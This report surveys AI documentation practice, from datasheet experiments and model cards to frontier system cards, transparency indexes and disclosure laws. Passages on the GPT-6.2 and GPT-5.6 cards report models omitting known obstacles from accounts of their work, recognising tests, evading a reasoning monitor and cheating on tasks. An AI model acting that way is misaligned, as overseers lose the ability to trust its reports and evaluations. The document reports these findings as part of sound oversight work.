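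Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a result at least this favorable to them would still turn up about 15% of the time. But the engineers' comments make the effect more believable, because four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet, two of them at the passage about consent. Boyd writes in the dissertation's abstract that engineers with datasheets noticed problems "earlier", but explains in the text that she wasn't confident enough in the timings to report them.

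The sessions took place in July 2020, when the protests over the killing of George Floyd had many people thinking about race and policing. Both groups saw the same news, but engineers may notice less at other times. Boyd's datasheet was also franker than most real ones. One engineer who read it closely was still partly reassured that it existed, because it suggested that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". A vague datasheet could reassure readers in the same way without raising any concerns. Another engineer read the whole document and joked that much of it had nothing to do with the task.

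No participant in these experiments released a model or had to decide whether to abandon one. The experiments provide some evidence that documentation gets people to notice problems, but no evidence about whether it reduces harm to people.

### Cards written by language models

Software could write model cards for developers who skip the task. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the files and papers belonging to 48 Hugging Face models and had it write their cards. Of these cards, 54.17% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section or subsection. The generated text differed more from the human-written text in sections that need judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. The quality of a card depended heavily on whether its model had an associated paper.

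Toma and colleagues tested their method under favorable conditions. They chose popular models whose existing cards ran to at least 1,000 words, and such models tend to have plenty of other documentation. A model with no card often has no paper either, so the method is likely to work worst for the models that most need cards. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), another project on writing cards automatically, also found almost nothing on safety, ethics or performance in its collection of model cards. Software that works from such material can only leave these sections blank or invent their contents.

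Gebru and colleagues objected to automating datasheets because writing them is supposed to make people reflect. The DocML result gives this view some support, since the people who added ethical considerations had prompts in front of them while they worked. But the objection applies only to some parts of a card. Typing out a file format or a license doesn't make anyone reflect, and software can copy these from the model's files. If nobody has tested whether the model works for older women, the files won't contain the answer.

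Toma and colleagues also built a tool that rearranges an existing card into the standard sections. It lost only a median of 4.5% of the items on a checklist, and it was instructed to write "Not available." wherever the original had nothing. This may be the safest use of automation for now, because it makes cards easier to compare and keeps the gaps visible.

### Scoring the developer

A developer can publish a good card for one model without disclosing how it obtains its data or how its products affect people. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, therefore scores the companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the data, labor and computing power behind a model, the model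 itself, and its use after release. One original indicator was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays to people who prepare data.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 40 |

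The three averages don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that transparency improved and then collapsed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, but it let companies submit reports containing information they had never published. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This is better evidence of an effect than anything from the model card experiments, because companies provided the information after outsiders with a public ranking asked for it.

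*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

Part of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stricter indicators probably don't fully explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, since IBM rose to 95, the highest score so far. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

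A company's score depends heavily on what the scorers count. Mamirov and colleagues built an automated index in which three language models vote on how fully a developer has documented each topic. It gave xAI about 80%, while the Stanford index by Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. The automated index puts 45% of its weight on safety tests and critical risks, whereas the Stanford index has many indicators on data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. A company that writes at length about its safety tests but says little about its data can therefore score well on the first index and poorly on the second. Both indexes measure disclosure, so a company can also earn points for describing a bad practice clearly.

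The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *What Carries Forward*, an October 2026 study of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, still used its indicators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but gain little from a very good one. If they are right, a public ranking can embarrass the worst performers into publishing more but gives the biggest developers little reason to go beyond average.

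## System cards of frontier developers, and the duty to publish them

The big companies in the middle of the Stanford ranking also write the longest documentation in the field. Much of it is in system cards, which are developers' reports on deployed AI systems, covering the model, its safeguards and its risk tests. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, with the system cards averaging about 30,700 words. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards of one or two pages. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a system card with most major releases, and the law now requires them to disclose some of the contents.

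### From model card to system card

OpenAI's early cards followed the original form closely. Its card for GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, listed out-of-scope uses, including any that required the generated text to be true. The 2021 card for CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, still included results by group. CLIP's accuracy at classifying gender in face photographs ranged from 96.5% for faces labeled White to 98.4% for faces labeled Middle Eastern.

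Meta shifted the focus of documentation from single models to whole products. In 2022 it published a trial "system card" for Instagram's feed ranking, which uses several models, and in 2023 it released 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram. The cards explain to ordinary users how the ranking works and how to influence it, but do not report test results.

OpenAI used the name "system card" for a document on its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and then for the 60-page GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which set the pattern for today's system cards. More than 50 outside experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and OpenAI compared an early version with the launch version to show what its safety training had changed. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. None of this fits the nine sections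 of a model card. In the accompanying technical report, however, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

Results by demographic group also shrank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, runs to more than 190 pages. According to its contents list, about 40 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), nearly 30 cover the model's own possible welfare, and about two cover a standard test of whether it relies on social stereotypes when answering questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading on demographic groups in its first nine sections, which fill 70 pages. General-purpose models are harder to test by group, but cards of this length have room for a comparison on a few common tasks.

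Developers now mostly list intended and prohibited uses in separate usage policies, which the cards link to. This is an improvement in one respect, because a usage policy contractually binds customers. The terms "model card" and "system card" still overlap. Google calls its documents model cards, and Anthropic had to correct "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

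### Following one claim through the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, opens with a summary of risk judgments. In one, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not able to replace the experts needed to develop new ones.

The two categories come from Anthropic's safety policy, and the July card for Opus 5 defines them. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These definitions can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document covering all the company's models,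 has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so anyone comparing the July and September verdicts should first check whether they use the same definitions.

The automated tests of CB-2 skills for Opus 5 included designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of AAV, a virus common in gene therapy, would package properly. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. Anthropic also uses trials that compare people working with and without the model, and experts who try to misuse it, though it may skip the most laborious methods for a model that doesn't advance the frontier.

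Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. To learn what those weaknesses were, readers have to consult another document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier.

Drawing conclusions from test results takes judgment. In July, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the older Mythos 5 on the automated tests, yet Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. That may well be right, since automated tests cover only part of what a weapons expert does, but nobody could conclude it from the scores alone. Anthropic also finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do.

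Based on this verdict, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the July card, the protections for CB-1 models include programs that screen conversations in real time, limits on who gets an exemption, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible".

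A reader can check whether this decision is consistent with the published definitions and the earlier cards, and outsiders can test how the released model answers. But they have to take Anthropic's word for how the version without safeguards performed, which weaknesses counted as disqualifying, and how secure the model is against theft. If the card doesn't specify which result would have led to the opposite decision, the reader is relying more on the company's judgment than on a test.

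Anthropic reports in the card that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its scientists and engineers in AI research, and that external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did part of that testing, with five tasks and ten business days of access. METR wrote that it did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's conclusion without confirming it, a difference that someone who reads only the one sentence in the summary could easily miss.

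### The GPT and Gemini cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. Like the Claude card, it discusses dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how the company uses the models internally. OpenAI's scale has the levels High and Critical. Both models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that reached High for AI self-improvement.

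Mowshowitz (2026) recounts some unflattering findings from OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major cards, credits OpenAI for reporting these findings plainly. He also argues that steady alignment scores are bad news if models increasingly recognize tests, because the scores then mean less each time. This is a serious problem for every system card, because adding more tests doesn't solve it.

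Google's cards are much shorter, and readers often need several of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from 2026, gives a few known limitations in a paragraph and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the rest and for acceptable uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers training data only by referring readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google analyzes the most severe risks in separate documents, such as Google DeepMind's frontier-safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Cross-references avoid repetition, but they make it hard to tell whether Google rechecked an old limitation for the new model or just carried it over.

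All three companies reveal very little about training data. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and says its web crawler follows site owners' instructions and avoids pages that require a login. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers data and training in about one page. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind listed kinds of material, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored zero on the Stanford index's question about the five largest sources of data from its own products. These descriptions are not detailed enough to answer a datasheet's 57 questions. A novelist can't find out from any of these cards whether a particular book is in the training data.

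### The missing cards of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be transparent about risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the card was still missing. A Google spokesperson said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Another representative had explained that the release was experimental, though anyone could already use the model.

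The card came out in mid-April and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more about training data and intended uses than its earlier cards. But in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review from the same month, Mowshowitz still contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests with Anthropic's 150 pages.

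OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". The argument has some merit, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, but a company that decides which of its models count as frontier can also decide when it has a duty to publish a card. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. It now publishes its system cards on a dedicated site with change logs, though its 2026 card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

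xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all, and researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. It posted a short card in August. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

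In each of these cases, publicity led the developer to publish something within weeks, but only after people had started using the model. A card is most useful before then.

### Self-written, selective and hard to compare

Developers write system cards about their own products and run most of the tests themselves. Outside testers can catch faults, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model has two layers of protection against biological misuse: its own refusals and separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the second layer was switched off. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test, well before the release on November 17. Variants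 with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed to the fault, but the repair restored the model's own refusals as a backup.

The developer sets the terms of such tests, however. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the Opus 5.5 card before METR signed off on it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had run on the same setup. Approval evidently doesn't block all unfavorable findings, but readers can't know what it does block.

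What outside evaluators can verify also depends on their access. METR (2026) based its summary in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card on access to the model and "some information" from Anthropic, and it directs readers to a later report that drew on far more internal material. Proposals for third-party audits would make such access normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, with several levels of assurance depending on how much the auditors can see. An audit could establish whether a company ran the tests it describes and whether it left out any with bad results. But it would cost more than a few days of testing, and auditors who depend on developers for their income would have a reason to be lenient.

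Companies also choose what to report. Mowshowitz complains that both Google and Anthropic describe tests from which they learned a lot and then withhold the results. There is a good case for withholding some information. A card that explained exactly where a model goes wrong in designing a pathogen would show an attacker which step needs other help, and a published trick for getting past a safeguard will be copied within hours. But these risks justify withholding only prompts and technical details, not the existence of a test, whether the model passed it, or results for different groups of users.

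Cards also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that they show safeguards at launch but not afterwards. SecureBio regularly gives public models 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%, so even launch figures from a careful test can be out of date within weeks. Change logs help readers track revisions to a card's text. The one for Opus 4.6 records that Anthropic had misquoted its own commitment as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability, when the correct wording was "all future frontier models", which covers fewer of them.

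Comparing cards is harder still. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of measurements and others only a handful. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of computing time for reasoning. Evaluation Cards, a format from 2026, and similar proposals would have everyone report tests in a common form. If a format requires those settings, readers can at least see when two scores aren't comparable, though companies could still choose not to run a test.

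### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must write what | Who can read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models: design, training, data, testing | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request; a shorter version goes to companies that build on the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
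| EU AI Act, training-data summary | The same providers | Everyone | The same |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Developers of frontier models, at each release | Everyone, with redactions | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers: safety framework and reports on new models | Everyone, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
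| NIST guidance | Nobody | Not applicable | None |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Even exempt models need a public summary of their training data.

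Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form covers where the data came from, how the provider selected it and tried to detect bias, and the computing power and energy used. This is the closest thing in law to a datasheet for a frontier model's data, but the public has no right to see the completed form. The public summary is much less detailed. Its template calls for large providers to list only the top 10% of scraped domain names by volume of content, so a small site may not appear.

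For models with systemic risk, the Code also calls for providers to send the AI Office a safety and security report that explains the risk tests and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases, it also calls for independent outside evaluation. Providers publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to prove another way that it obeys the Act.

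California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish each new model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and kinds of output. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information satisfies the law, which is probably why companies keep the format. Anthropic maintains a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU Code. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

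SB 53 does not require developers to report results by group or describe their training data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contains personal information, but it sets no penalty of its own.

SB 53 also makes large developers liable for false statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in the system card, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the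 wording was ambiguous. The group could not have made its case if the two documents had not been public, but only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

No one appears to have been fined so far under SB 53 or the EU AI Act for a missing or inadequate document. This is unsurprising in the EU, because the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

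New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, relies on voluntary guidance, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organizations document a system's purpose, limits and test results. NIST has also begun drafting a standard for documenting datasets and models. Its guidance has some indirect force in California, where large developers must explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks. Federal purchasing rules may matter more, because a White House memorandum from December 2025 directs agencies to ask vendors of large language models for model, system or data cards, and vendors that don't provide them could lose sales.
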